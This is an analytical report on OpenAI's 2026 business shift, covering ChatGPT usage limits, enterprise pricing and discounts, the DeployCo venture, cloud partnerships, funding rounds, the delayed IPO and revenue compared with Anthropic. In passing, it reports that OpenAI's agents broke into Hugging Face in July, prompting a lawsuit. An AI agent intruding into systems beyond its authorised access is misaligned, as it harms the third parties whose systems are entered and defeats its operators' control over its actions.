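OpenAI also introduced Space, where people and agents keep and edit shared files, and Pages, its own kind of document. It added a tool for making slides in October. Shipper found that an agent edits a Google document very slowly, because it has to use a screen designed for people, and that OpenAI's own documents had no such delay. This gives OpenAI a practical reason to build an office suite, though it had also released a ChatGPT add-in for Microsoft Word twelve days before the conference.

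Other companies could now build interactive panels and file editors that open inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) says developers could reach 1.2 billion users this way. These additions and restaurant booking, which OpenAI had added in August, made ChatGPT more like WeChat than the March plan had suggested. Shipper liked the ambition but worried that by adding so much at once, OpenAI would lose the simplicity that had made Codex excellent.

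### Usage limits

Through November, subscribers had separate limits for Chat, while Work and Codex shared an allowance that larger jobs used up faster. Vaughan (2026) complained in *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool* that ChatGPT's Excel add-in and the workspace agents also drew on this allowance, so programmers could lose Codex time to tasks they did elsewhere.

OpenAI kept changing the rules:

- On 12 July it temporarily removed a limit on use in any five-hour period and restored everyone's full weekly allowance.
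- On 25 August it brought the five-hour limit back for Plus subscribers.
- On 29 September it reopened the $200 Pro plan to new customers and told some existing ones that it would reduce their allowance. It also launched a $500 plan.
- On 29 October it canceled that reduction and doubled the allowance on the $100 and $500 plans.
- In late November it announced that Chat would share an allowance with Work and Codex from December.

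According to Android Authority, Sottiaux gave two reasons for the August change. It would help OpenAI manage its compute, and Plus subscribers, who tend to be casual or new users, often used up their weekly allowance by accident and didn't understand why they were locked out. The second reason is believable, but the change was worse for anyone who wanted to use the week's allowance on one long job. A Business customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex allowance for ChatGPT Business seats feels much less durable than Plus*, that the Codex allowance ran out much faster than on the Plus plan. That is only one person's experience, and OpenAI's changing rules made such comparisons hard to check.

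On 24 November OpenAI began giving a small group of Pro subscribers a version of ChatGPT that combines Chat and Work, ahead of a wider release. Sottiaux announced the trial on X, but Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that the new usage limits for the Plus, Pro and Business plans appeared on a support page. OpenAI will count tokens instead of messages, so a question about a long document will use more of the allowance than a short one. Chats with Instant, the fastest kind, don't count toward the limits.

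Codex and ChatGPT's reasoning models now draw on the same allowance. Previously, a programmer who had used up her Codex allowance could still discuss the problem with a reasoning model. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* reported that subscribers were annoyed. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (2026), OpenAI replied that most people would reach their limits less often than before, but conceded that a small share of its heaviest users might reach them sooner.

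Both statements can be true if the new allowance is larger than either old one but smaller than the two combined. Suppose a plan used to include 100 units of chat and 100 of agent work a week, and OpenAI replaced them with a single allowance of 150. Someone who needs 10 units of chat and 120 of agent work used to run out and now doesn't, while someone who needs 90 of each never ran out but now will. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real sizes of the allowances, so subscribers can't work out in advance which group they are in.

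### What a user still has to choose

OpenAI has removed some overlapping features as well as adding new ones. Pulse, which had survived the March cuts, ended in June, and OpenAI moved its daily suggestions into scheduled tasks. The company stopped people from starting new group chats in July. It also plans to retire custom GPTs, the personalized chatbots that users could build, and to move them to plugins. But in early December a subscriber could still face all of these choices:

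| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| View in the desktop app | ChatGPT or Codex |
| Mode within ChatGPT | Chat or Work, except in the November trial |
| Agent | A new conversation or, on some plans, a dot |
| Place where the job runs | OpenAI's servers or the user's computer |
| Browser | The built-in one, an extension or the cloud browser |
| Place for shared work | A Project or a Space |
| Model | Several, with different speeds and amounts of reasoning |

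Most people will never see the whole list, because free users don't have a dot and people who only chat can ignore Codex. For people who use agents, a wrong choice can have consequences. The restaurant search that OpenAI added in August works in Chat but not in Work. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* explains that Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work and Codex, but need a more expensive plan to use the version in Chat.

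The trial that joins Chat and Work should remove the most common of these choices if OpenAI extends it to everyone. But in September the company added a choice for Plus and Pro users when it stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching them from Instant to a reasoning model for hard questions. They now have to choose the model themselves, and under the December rules that choice also determines whether the question counts against their allowance.

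## How did OpenAI try to win business customers?

OpenAI offered companies better terms while individual subscribers complained about usage limits. It changed how it charged companies, placed engineers with some of them, began selling through Microsoft's rivals and gave discounts of 30% or more. The discounts produced the clearest gains, mostly among software companies that can switch models within hours. Large companies in other industries often need help putting agents to use, and OpenAI has shown fewer results with them.

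### Paying by the seat or by use

A company can pay for ChatGPT by the seat, with a fixed fee for each employee who has an account, or by use, with a charge for the tokens its employees and agents consume. Seats are easy to budget for, and OpenAI collects the fee even for employees who never log in. But as with flat-fee consumer plans, heavy agent users can cost OpenAI more than it charges for them.

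Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 employees chat occasionally and use $5 worth of tokens a month each, while the other 100 run agents and use $200 worth each.

| Pricing | Monthly bill now | After agent use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| $20 a seat | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tokens at full price | $24,500 | $44,500 |
| Tokens at half price | $12,250 | $22,250 |

The limits on each seat would prevent some of that doubling, but OpenAI assumed in its March strategy that companies would use agents more and more.

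Under usage pricing, customers risk an unexpected bill. An Uber executive said the company had spent its entire 2026 budget for agents well before the year ended, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Price Cuts as Competition With Anthropic Takes Shape*.

ChatGPT seats probably supplied only a minority of OpenAI's business revenue even before the shift. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT in February. At $20 each, they would pay $180 million a month, less than a quarter of the roughly $800 million a month that enterprise customers were paying by March. Some seats cost more than $20, but much of the remaining revenue presumably came from the API.

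In December, OpenAI gave California's state agencies an unusually generous version of usage pricing. They pay no fee per user and half the normal price for what they use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*. An agency can therefore give everyone an account and pay nothing for those who don't use it. In return for the discount, OpenAI gets the chance to become the everyday tool of a very large workforce. Anthropic had made a similar deal with the state months earlier. California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks before OpenAI's deal.

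### Frontier, a platform for company agents

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform where a company can build and supervise its AI agents. Frontier is for the people who run a company's systems, while ChatGPT Work helps individual employees with their own tasks. Frontier connects agents to the company's data and applications, and gives each agent an identity and permissions. For example, an insurer could let an agent read claims and draft payments but require a person to send the money.

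This addresses the problem of an agent that acts through an accountant's login and leaves only her name in the records. It also makes OpenAI harder to replace. A company that only sends text to an API can switch to another model fairly easily, but leaving takes more work once it has set up permissions and connections for hundreds of agents in Frontier, although the platform can also manage agents from other suppliers.

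### Engineers, consultants and private equity

Many large companies buy access to a model and then struggle to build anything useful with it. OpenAI sends some of them "forward deployed engineers", who work with the customer's staff to design and build an application. A project usually involves one to five of these engineers and can last from a few months to several years, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

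The method is expensive. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, a team of three costs $1.2 million, so the customer has to pay for the work directly or buy a lot of tokens afterwards. The method makes sense for a large bank but not for a company with 50 ChatGPT seats.

In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), to do this on a larger scale. DeployCo first bought Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers. OpenAI later bought another firm, Northslope, which brought the number of deployment engineers to several hundred. OpenAI is also lending DeployCo some of its own engineers. When the Journal reported on it, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to favor companies that had long worked with OpenAI.

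The private equity firm TPG led a $4 billion investment in DeployCo, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield among the other investors. OpenAI keeps control of the company. If it does so by owning more than half the shares, the $4 billion bought less than half, and DeployCo was worth more than $8 billion including the new money. OpenAI could also keep control through special voting rights, in which case the value could be lower.

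The investors' money lets OpenAI hire hundreds of engineers without paying for all of them itself. In return, OpenAI gives up part of any profit from their work, but it can still sell tokens to the customers. TPG sees a market for AI services worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Private equity firms also own many ordinary businesses, which DeployCo could presumably serve. If a firm cuts costs at a company it owns, it can later sell that company for more.

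OpenAI is also putting $150 million into a network of partners that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain & Company and Accenture. These firms already advise the executives OpenAI wants to reach, and their clients pay for the consultants' time. OpenAI gets a much larger sales force than it could hire, but the consultants can recommend Anthropic just as easily. DeployCo also competes with them for some work.

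The best-measured example is BBVA, a large Spanish bank and a founding partner of DeployCo. Its risk team had spent months trying to build an AI tool for analyzing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some agents check others' output. According to 赵, the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

That is a large improvement, and useful if analysts check the results. But a tool that is wrong one time in five can't be left to approve loans by itself. The figure also comes from a customer with a close relationship to OpenAI, and it measures one tool's accuracy rather than the money the bank saved.

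### Selling through Microsoft's rivals

Large companies often buy AI from the cloud provider that already runs their systems. MZ (2026), who spent nine years signing big contracts for Microsoft's cloud, Azure, describes how the sales team looked for heavy users, learned which projects they were planning and got them to commit those projects to Azure. A company that has made a similar commitment to Amazon has good reason to buy its AI from Amazon too. Its security staff have probably already approved Amazon, and it may not want to manage another supplier.

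For years OpenAI had trouble reaching business customers because Microsoft was the only major cloud provider allowed to offer OpenAI's models. The two companies revised their contract in October 2025 so that OpenAI could develop products with others. But Microsoft kept its exclusive rights over "stateless" API requests, in which the service carries over no information from one request to the next. Many applications work this way, so the restriction still covered a large part of the API business.

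In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which was also investing in the company. That spring Microsoft agreed to end its exclusivity, so Amazon and Google could offer OpenAI's products to their customers. Microsoft still has royalty-free rights to OpenAI's most advanced models through 2032 and a 27% stake in the company, according to NeuronFeed. As a shareholder, Microsoft benefits when OpenAI sells through Amazon. OpenAI has also committed to spend more than $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

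Microsoft was already selling Claude alongside OpenAI's models, and it told investors that the number of its customers using both had doubled in a quarter. It also competes with OpenAI directly. ARPU's *Microsoft's Thin Layer Prophecy* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft told staff at a sales meeting to present rival models as "slower, less accurate" and less secure than its own complete system.

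Friar said in a November interview that the old contract had restricted OpenAI, and that she had learned from Anthropic's success how powerful it was to sell through several clouds (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). She expects these sales to help OpenAI a great deal in 2027.

Her explanation is plausible for large companies, but it doesn't fully explain Anthropic's success. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's figures, which count businesses that pay an AI company directly and so probably miss most sales through Amazon and Google. OpenAI will presumably have to share the revenue from cloud sales, as Anthropic does.

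### Discounts

OpenAI had long given discounts to customers who bought more. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s discount war with Microsoft sparks enterprise shakeup as partners become rivals*, OpenAI took 10% to 20% off ChatGPT for companies that also bought tools like Codex or committed to heavier use of the API. Microsoft lost some deals because it wouldn't match those prices.

By June 2026 OpenAI was considering much larger price cuts because it expected Anthropic to lower its prices too, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic*, 2026). By August it had cut the price of Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. The lower price helped persuade Replit, which makes a popular coding app, to use Luna for a free version of its service, according to *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini,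 2026).

In October, The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* described how OpenAI was winning business from Anthropic, one customer at a time. The terms below come from 智东西's detailed Chinese account of that report, *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单！打“骨折”、送额度、配工程师，就为了抢Anthropic客户* (2026).

| Customer | What OpenAI offered | Result by late October |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, coding app | More than 30% off | Moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI |
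| Rippling, HR software | Lower costs | OpenAI's models did 52% of its coding work |
| DataCamp, job training | 40% off, if it used Codex | Still considering the offer |
| Atomicwork, IT support software | Free credits | Began training new engineers on Codex |
| An American bank | Twice the accounts for the same fee | Stayed with ChatGPT |

Replit is the biggest case, with an OpenAI contract worth more than $100 million a year. At a 30% discount, $100 million buys tokens that would sell for about $143 million at list price, so OpenAI gave up roughly $43 million a year to get the business. Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would only renew an earlier discount if Replit promised to spend more. To switch, Replit spent a few hours changing its code and several days adjusting its product, less time than it had spent negotiating with Anthropic.

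In May, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work done by Rippling's engineers, and OpenAI's handled 16%. By October, Anthropic's share had fallen to 18% and OpenAI's had risen to 52%. Other suppliers' share rose only from 27% to 30%, so OpenAI gained nearly all the share that Anthropic lost. Rippling's chief executive, Parker Conrad, said the company wanted to reduce costs and found OpenAI cheaper, according to 新浪财经's *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著 多家Anthropic客户编码* (2026). If OpenAI charged less for the same work, its share of Rippling's spending was probably smaller than its share of the work.

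DataCamp's chief executive estimated that a complete switch, with the discount, could cut the related costs by 80% to 90%. Most of that saving would have to come from cheaper models or from using fewer tokens. Even with 40% off, DataCamp would save 80% only if its bill at OpenAI's list prices were a third of what it was paying Anthropic.

The bank's deal was much smaller. The bank had begun to consider moving some work to Claude when OpenAI let it double its accounts to 500 for the same price, about $40,000 a year. This cut the monthly price per account from about $13 to less than $7. OpenAI earned nothing extra, but it kept Anthropic from winning the bank's business and gave 250 more employees a reason to start using ChatGPT.

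Atomicwork was still far from switching to Codex, even though it received free credits from OpenAI and from Khosla Ventures, an investor in OpenAI. Over about a year, the company expected to spend almost $300,000 on Codex, up from nearly nothing, and around $2 million on Anthropic's Claude Code, or 87% of the total.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not try to match every offer. Big customers of both companies commit to spending a set amount in return for a discount. According to Parekh, Anthropic ends the discount when a customer reaches the limit in its contract, and the customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay higher prices. OpenAI gives customers time to renegotiate. Anthropic's policy protects its income from customers who can't easily leave, but the end of a discount is also a good time for them to ask OpenAI for a quote.

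Anthropic could have afforded to give more away. It has told partners that its gross margin on existing models is about 75%, according to Parekh. At that margin, tokens that sell for $100 cost $25 to produce, so even with a 40% discount Anthropic would keep $35. OpenAI was in a weaker position to compete on price, since it expected to spend well more than its revenue on compute in 2026, although that includes the cost of developing new models.

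Instead, Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September at a lower price. It cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5. That was less than half OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra at the time, so OpenAI's reputation for being cheaper depended on its discounts and smaller models. The two models were close in quality. Opus 5.5 scored one point higher overall in Artificial Analysis's ratings and did somewhat better on a test of real coding tasks.

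OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in customer spending on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Anthropic quickly regained the lead with its new model, Opus 5.5, and by mid-October OpenRouter customers were spending about twice as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's, 智东西 reported.

### What fast switching means for both companies

Parekh points out that the first companies to switch were mostly those that resell AI inside their own apps. These companies can gain a lot from cheaper tokens. For example, if a coding app charges its users $100 and pays $80 for tokens, it keeps $20. A 30% discount lowers its token bill to $56 and more than doubles what it keeps, to $44. Its users may not notice any difference.

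OpenAI can therefore win a nine-figure contract in a few weeks, and could lose it almost as quickly if Anthropic releases a better model or offers a lower price. This is probably why OpenAI tied DataCamp's discount to using Codex. Engineers who have built their habits and plugins around Codex are harder to move to a competitor than software that only calls a model. Because customers can switch quickly, Anthropic can charge more only while they think its models are clearly better. Some of Anthropic's largest customers, including Microsoft and Meta, are also developing their own alternatives.

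Both companies want to keep customers through longer or larger commitments. Software sellers usually ask for more at the annual renewal, but Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* reports that some big customers were resisting that autumn. A buyer that expects prices to keep falling has little reason to commit to next year's spending at this year's rates.

### Can low prices win large companies?

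Discounts may well not be enough. Tokens are often a small part of what an AI project costs a large company, which also has to prepare its data, change how people work and check the results. BBVA's team needed a better design for its tool, which cheaper tokens would not have provided. One executive quoted by PYMNTS found it hard to connect AI's gains in coding with improvements that customers could see, and a discount would reduce the money wasted on such a project without showing whether it was worth doing.

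The bank that kept ChatGPT and the deals Microsoft lost are evidence against this. But in those cases, employees were using a chatbot for tasks like writing advertisements and job descriptions, where mistakes are easy to catch. A company has more to worry about when it gives an agent access to its payments or customer records.

A business buyer wants to know who can see its data and whether the supplier will train on it. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. The buyer also needs records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and some protection against prompt injection. Microsoft made security part of its sales pitch against OpenAI, so it evidently thinks the subject matters to these customers. The Hugging Face break-in probably made it harder for OpenAI to reassure them.

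Reliability gives companies another reason to keep two suppliers. A company that runs its customer service on one model loses that service during an outage unless it has a second model ready to switch to. Many of the businesses that buy both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may want to keep buying both, whatever discount either company offers.

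## Where did the $122 billion come from, and on what terms?

OpenAI's chips, engineers and discounts cost more than its customers were paying, so it needed investors to cover the difference. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI announced on 31 March 2026. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing power. Much of the money was due later, and $35 billion came with conditions. All three companies agreed in February to invest, before Simo told staff to drop side quests, so OpenAI can't have changed direction simply to win their money.

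### Who promised what

The $122 billion includes the $110 billion that OpenAI announced on 27 February. The three companies supplied most of the final total, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026) noted. On 24 March, the day OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Friar confirmed that the company was also raising money from other investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) put this additional funding at about $10 billion, and it reached about $12 billion by the close.

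| Investor | Promised | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first part | $15 billion | Due on 31 March 2026 |
| Amazon, second part | $35 billion | When Amazon chose, or on a milestone or stock market listing |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Three installments planned during 2026 |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Three installments planned during 2026 |
| Others | About $12 billion | Not disclosed |

The others included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Abu Dhabi's MGX, the fund manager T. Rowe Price, and TPG, which led the investment in DeployCo two months later. Microsoft also invested, but OpenAI didn't disclose how much. More than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through their banks, the first time OpenAI had raised money that way. Separately from the $122 billion, OpenAI had a credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks, which it had not used.

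### How much had arrived by the end of March?

The $122 billion was committed capital, so OpenAI could announce the total before receiving all of it. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reported that Nvidia and SoftBank would pay in installments, though the terms were still under negotiation at the time. If each company paid a third at the start and the smaller investors paid in full, OpenAI had received about $47 billion by the end of March, or 39% of the announced total.

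The second part of Amazon's investment, 29% of the round, had the most complicated terms. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the company could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but would have to buy them all if OpenAI went public in the United States or if certain milestones, which Amazon didn't name, were met. The agreement would end if Amazon hadn't invested the full amount by 31 December 2028.

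GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found that the companies had blacked out the milestone in the public version of the contract. Some reporters guessed it was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," but that doesn't rule out a contract in which AGI triggers a payment.

Amazon paid early, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion between 30 June and 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. At least the first purchase was probably voluntary, because reaching the milestone would have forced Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, and Amazon bought them over two quarters. The exception would be if those five days included the end of June.

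The price was also attractive, because Amazon had the right to buy at the February price and by late June Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. But that doesn't explain why Amazon bought so soon, since it could have kept the option until 2028. It may have wanted to help a large customer that needed cash.

### How investors arrived at $852 billion

A company's pre-money valuation is what investors agree it is worth before they add their cash. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation:

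$730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion

At the $852 billion valuation, the new investors were buying 14.3% of OpenAI, and Amazon's $50 billion would buy 5.9%. The valuation includes all the promised money, even the $35 billion that Amazon could at that point have held back for years.

Investors valued OpenAI at about 35 times its annualized revenue of $24 billion because they expected it to grow. If they eventually valued it at ten times its revenue, which would still be generous for a mature company, it would need about $85 billion of revenue a year to match its March valuation.

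A private valuation is also less reliable than a stock market price. Amazon bought preferred stock, shares whose owners usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders do if a company fails or is sold for a low price. The valuation is calculated as if every OpenAI share were worth as much as these better-protected ones.

Amazon and Nvidia, which supplied about two thirds of the round, had another reason to accept a high price, because they could expect OpenAI to spend heavily on their products. Including SoftBank, a partner in OpenAI's data centers, companies that do business with OpenAI supplied at least 90%. The investments by T. Rowe Price and the other financial investors are better evidence that the price was reasonable, but they were much smaller.

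### Suppliers that fund their customer

When a supplier invests in a customer, some of the money can come back as sales. Newsquawk described such investments by cloud companies as a recurring pattern in AI and asked how much of the money returns as spending on compute (*Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, 2026).

Nvidia's case is simpler. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI uses the money to rent computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia then has its $10 billion back and reports it as extra revenue. It has in effect swapped chips for OpenAI shares, and the chips cost it far less than $10 billion to make. OpenAI uses Nvidia chips to train its models and for most of its other work, so much of Nvidia's money could plausibly return this way.

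Amazon's investment is tied by contract to OpenAI's orders. OpenAI already had a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and in February it agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years. It also promised to use 2 gigawatts' worth of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. If the two companies had ended their collaboration agreement, Amazon's obligation to invest the $35 billion would have ended too.

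These arrangements create two problems for anyone judging the industry from outside. The supplier's sales look like independent demand even though its own money paid for some of them. The risks are also concentrated, because if OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon and Nvidia would lose orders while their shares in OpenAI fell in value.

Amazon replies that it doesn't need to buy customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that even $220 billion of capital spending this year would leave it short of capacity (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). In October he told investors that as Amazon installed capacity, customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

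The figures partly support him. AWS sales rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter. Spread evenly, OpenAI's new $100 billion commitment comes to about $3.1 billion a quarter, or 7% of AWS's third-quarter sales. The Trainium part doesn't start to grow until 2027, according to Amazon (2026), so it can't explain this year's sales. Amazon's $50 billion would also cover only about 36% of the $138 billion OpenAI has agreed to spend with AWS.

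But Anthropic, another big AWS customer, also received $10 billion from Amazon in the second quarter, so some of the demand Jassy described came from companies that Amazon funds. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated over the 12 months to September. If AI companies need less capacity than they have ordered, Amazon will already have paid to build it.

### What OpenAI has promised to spend

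By July, OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The March round would cover 18% of that. If the total includes all of the $250 billion promised to Microsoft and the $138 billion promised to Amazon, those two commitments account for well over half of it.

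By then, OpenAI had already lowered its stated spending plans. In November 2025, Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The cut is smaller than it looks because the periods differ. The first figure averages $175 billion a year, and the second averages $120 billion a year over five years. July's total of $665 billion doesn't necessarily exceed the new target, since some of the contracts run past 2030.

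OpenAI can afford these contracts only if the chips bring in enough revenue. Friar's figures for 2023 to 2025 showed about $10 billion of annualized revenue for each gigawatt of compute. At that ratio, 2 gigawatts of Trainium would correspond to about $20 billion of revenue a year. The new AWS commitment averages $12.5 billion a year, which would leave about $7.5 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. But price cuts could lower the ratio, and the payments to Amazon may also cover services other than Trainium. OpenAI has developed its own chip with Broadcom for running models, which could reduce its costs.

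### Did the money cause the shift?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank commit $110 billion |
| Mid-March | Simo tells staff to stop chasing side quests |
| 19 March | The superapp plan becomes public |
| 24 March | OpenAI announces Sora's closure, and Friar confirms that it is raising more money |
| 31 March | OpenAI announces the full $122 billion and makes its case for the superapp |

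Ninety percent of the money came from investors who had committed before any of the changes became public. They may have known changes were coming, but there is no public sign that they demanded them. The late March announcements could have helped raise only the last $12 billion, and most of those investors were probably well into negotiations by then.

OpenAI had just secured $110 billion, so it could have kept paying for Sora. Its decision to close Sora anyway fits the explanation that chips were scarcer than money. Building data centers with new funding takes time, and the Trainium capacity OpenAI ordered in February was at least ten months away.

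Amazon's deal pushed OpenAI toward business customers. AWS became the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for company agents, and the two companies agreed to build a service that lets agents remember earlier work and act across several systems. OpenAI promised Amazon these business products about two weeks before Simo's speech. The deal probably reinforced a choice OpenAI was already making, since it had introduced Frontier earlier that month.

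The planned public offering is a more plausible financial motive. OpenAI hoped to list in late 2026, and a listing would have forced Amazon to pay its $35 billion. In June, *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) linked the remaking of ChatGPT to the coming offering. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to cut costs, as OpenAI did with Sora, and to present one clear product.

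OpenAI kept to the strategy after the offering slipped and Amazon had paid. It released ChatGPT Work and announced the end of Atlas in July, and expanded its business products that autumn. This suggests that the offering and Amazon's condition were not the main reasons for the shift, though the offering may have influenced the timing and the sales pitch.

### Why the public offering slipped to 2027

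*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported on 29 June that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman gave a different reason on 11 September, telling Fortune that concerns about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment" for a listing and that OpenAI felt no pressure to hold one. Days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of moving quickly and irresponsibly.

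Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present problems. The dates give that doubt some support, because OpenAI was already considering a delay before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The safety crisis therefore can't have been the original reason, but it could still have convinced OpenAI to delay, since a company under that much scrutiny would have struggled to sell shares. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

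### The round at $1.25 trillion

Because of the delay, OpenAI had to fund several more months of operations before it could sell shares to the public. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor demand fell short. By late October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. People familiar with the talks called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to the public offering, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI then also reduced the amount it sought to as much as $20 billion.

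Investors sent the first $11 billion on 6 November. CNBC put the total at $15 billion six days later, but the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion in December. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

OpenAI's later efforts to raise money don't fit well with the word "opportunistic", which suggests a company taking money because it is easy to get. OpenAI extended the deadline for investors to join. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a financial adviser told the Financial Times there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, and that not one wealthy client had shown interest. That is one adviser's experience, but it contrasts with March, when individuals put in $3 billion through their banks.

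Investors complained that OpenAI disclosed too little about its finances and spent cash too fast. They had also had an alternative since November, when Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). Landymore added that AI shares in general had been falling, so investors' doubts were not limited to OpenAI.

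The lower target was still 47% above the March valuation. OpenAI's annualized revenue had roughly doubled over the same period, to about $50 billion, so the target was about 25 times revenue, down from 35 in March. At that price, Amazon's $50 billion stake would be worth roughly $72 billion on paper. Amazon can't easily find out whether anyone would pay that much until OpenAI goes public.

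## Did the shift pay off by the end of 2026?

The shift partly paid off. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, and businesses supplied about half of total revenue. But sales barely grew in October and November, OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned, and Anthropic's revenue was much larger. Better models, new agents and lower prices probably all contributed to the rebound, but OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much each added.

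### Revenue by quarter

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Growth | Anthropic revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | – | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $6.7 billion | 18% | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | Almost 50% | $17.0 billion | 47% |

OpenAI's first-quarter figure is Sacra's estimate. Its later figures come from press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic published its own figures in October and November, when it filed to go public.

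The second quarter, OpenAI's first full quarter after the March decision, was weak. OpenAI earned an average of $2.2 billion a month from April to June, only about 12% more than the $2 billion it earned in March. Weekly Codex users more than doubled between the end of March and early June, but they evidently weren't bringing in much money yet. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and passed OpenAI's for the first time. Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August.

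Brockman admitted on 4 November that the first half of the year had been quite difficult, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). In April he had told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had caught up in coding.

OpenAI did much better in the third quarter, when its revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, put revenue at nearly three times its level a year earlier, while 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) put it at about 2.6 times. OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic that quarter, but Anthropic added $5.4 billion in revenue to OpenAI's $3.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's.

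### Do the enterprise figures fit together?

In a 10 November interview, Friar said enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue had risen 20%, with each now supplying half of the total, 杨 reported. Second-quarter revenue can be calculated by working backward from the $10 billion total.

| | Third quarter | Growth | Implied second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | $5.0 billion | 100% | $2.5 billion |
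| Consumer | $5.0 billion | 20% | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $10.0 billion | 50% | $6.7 billion |

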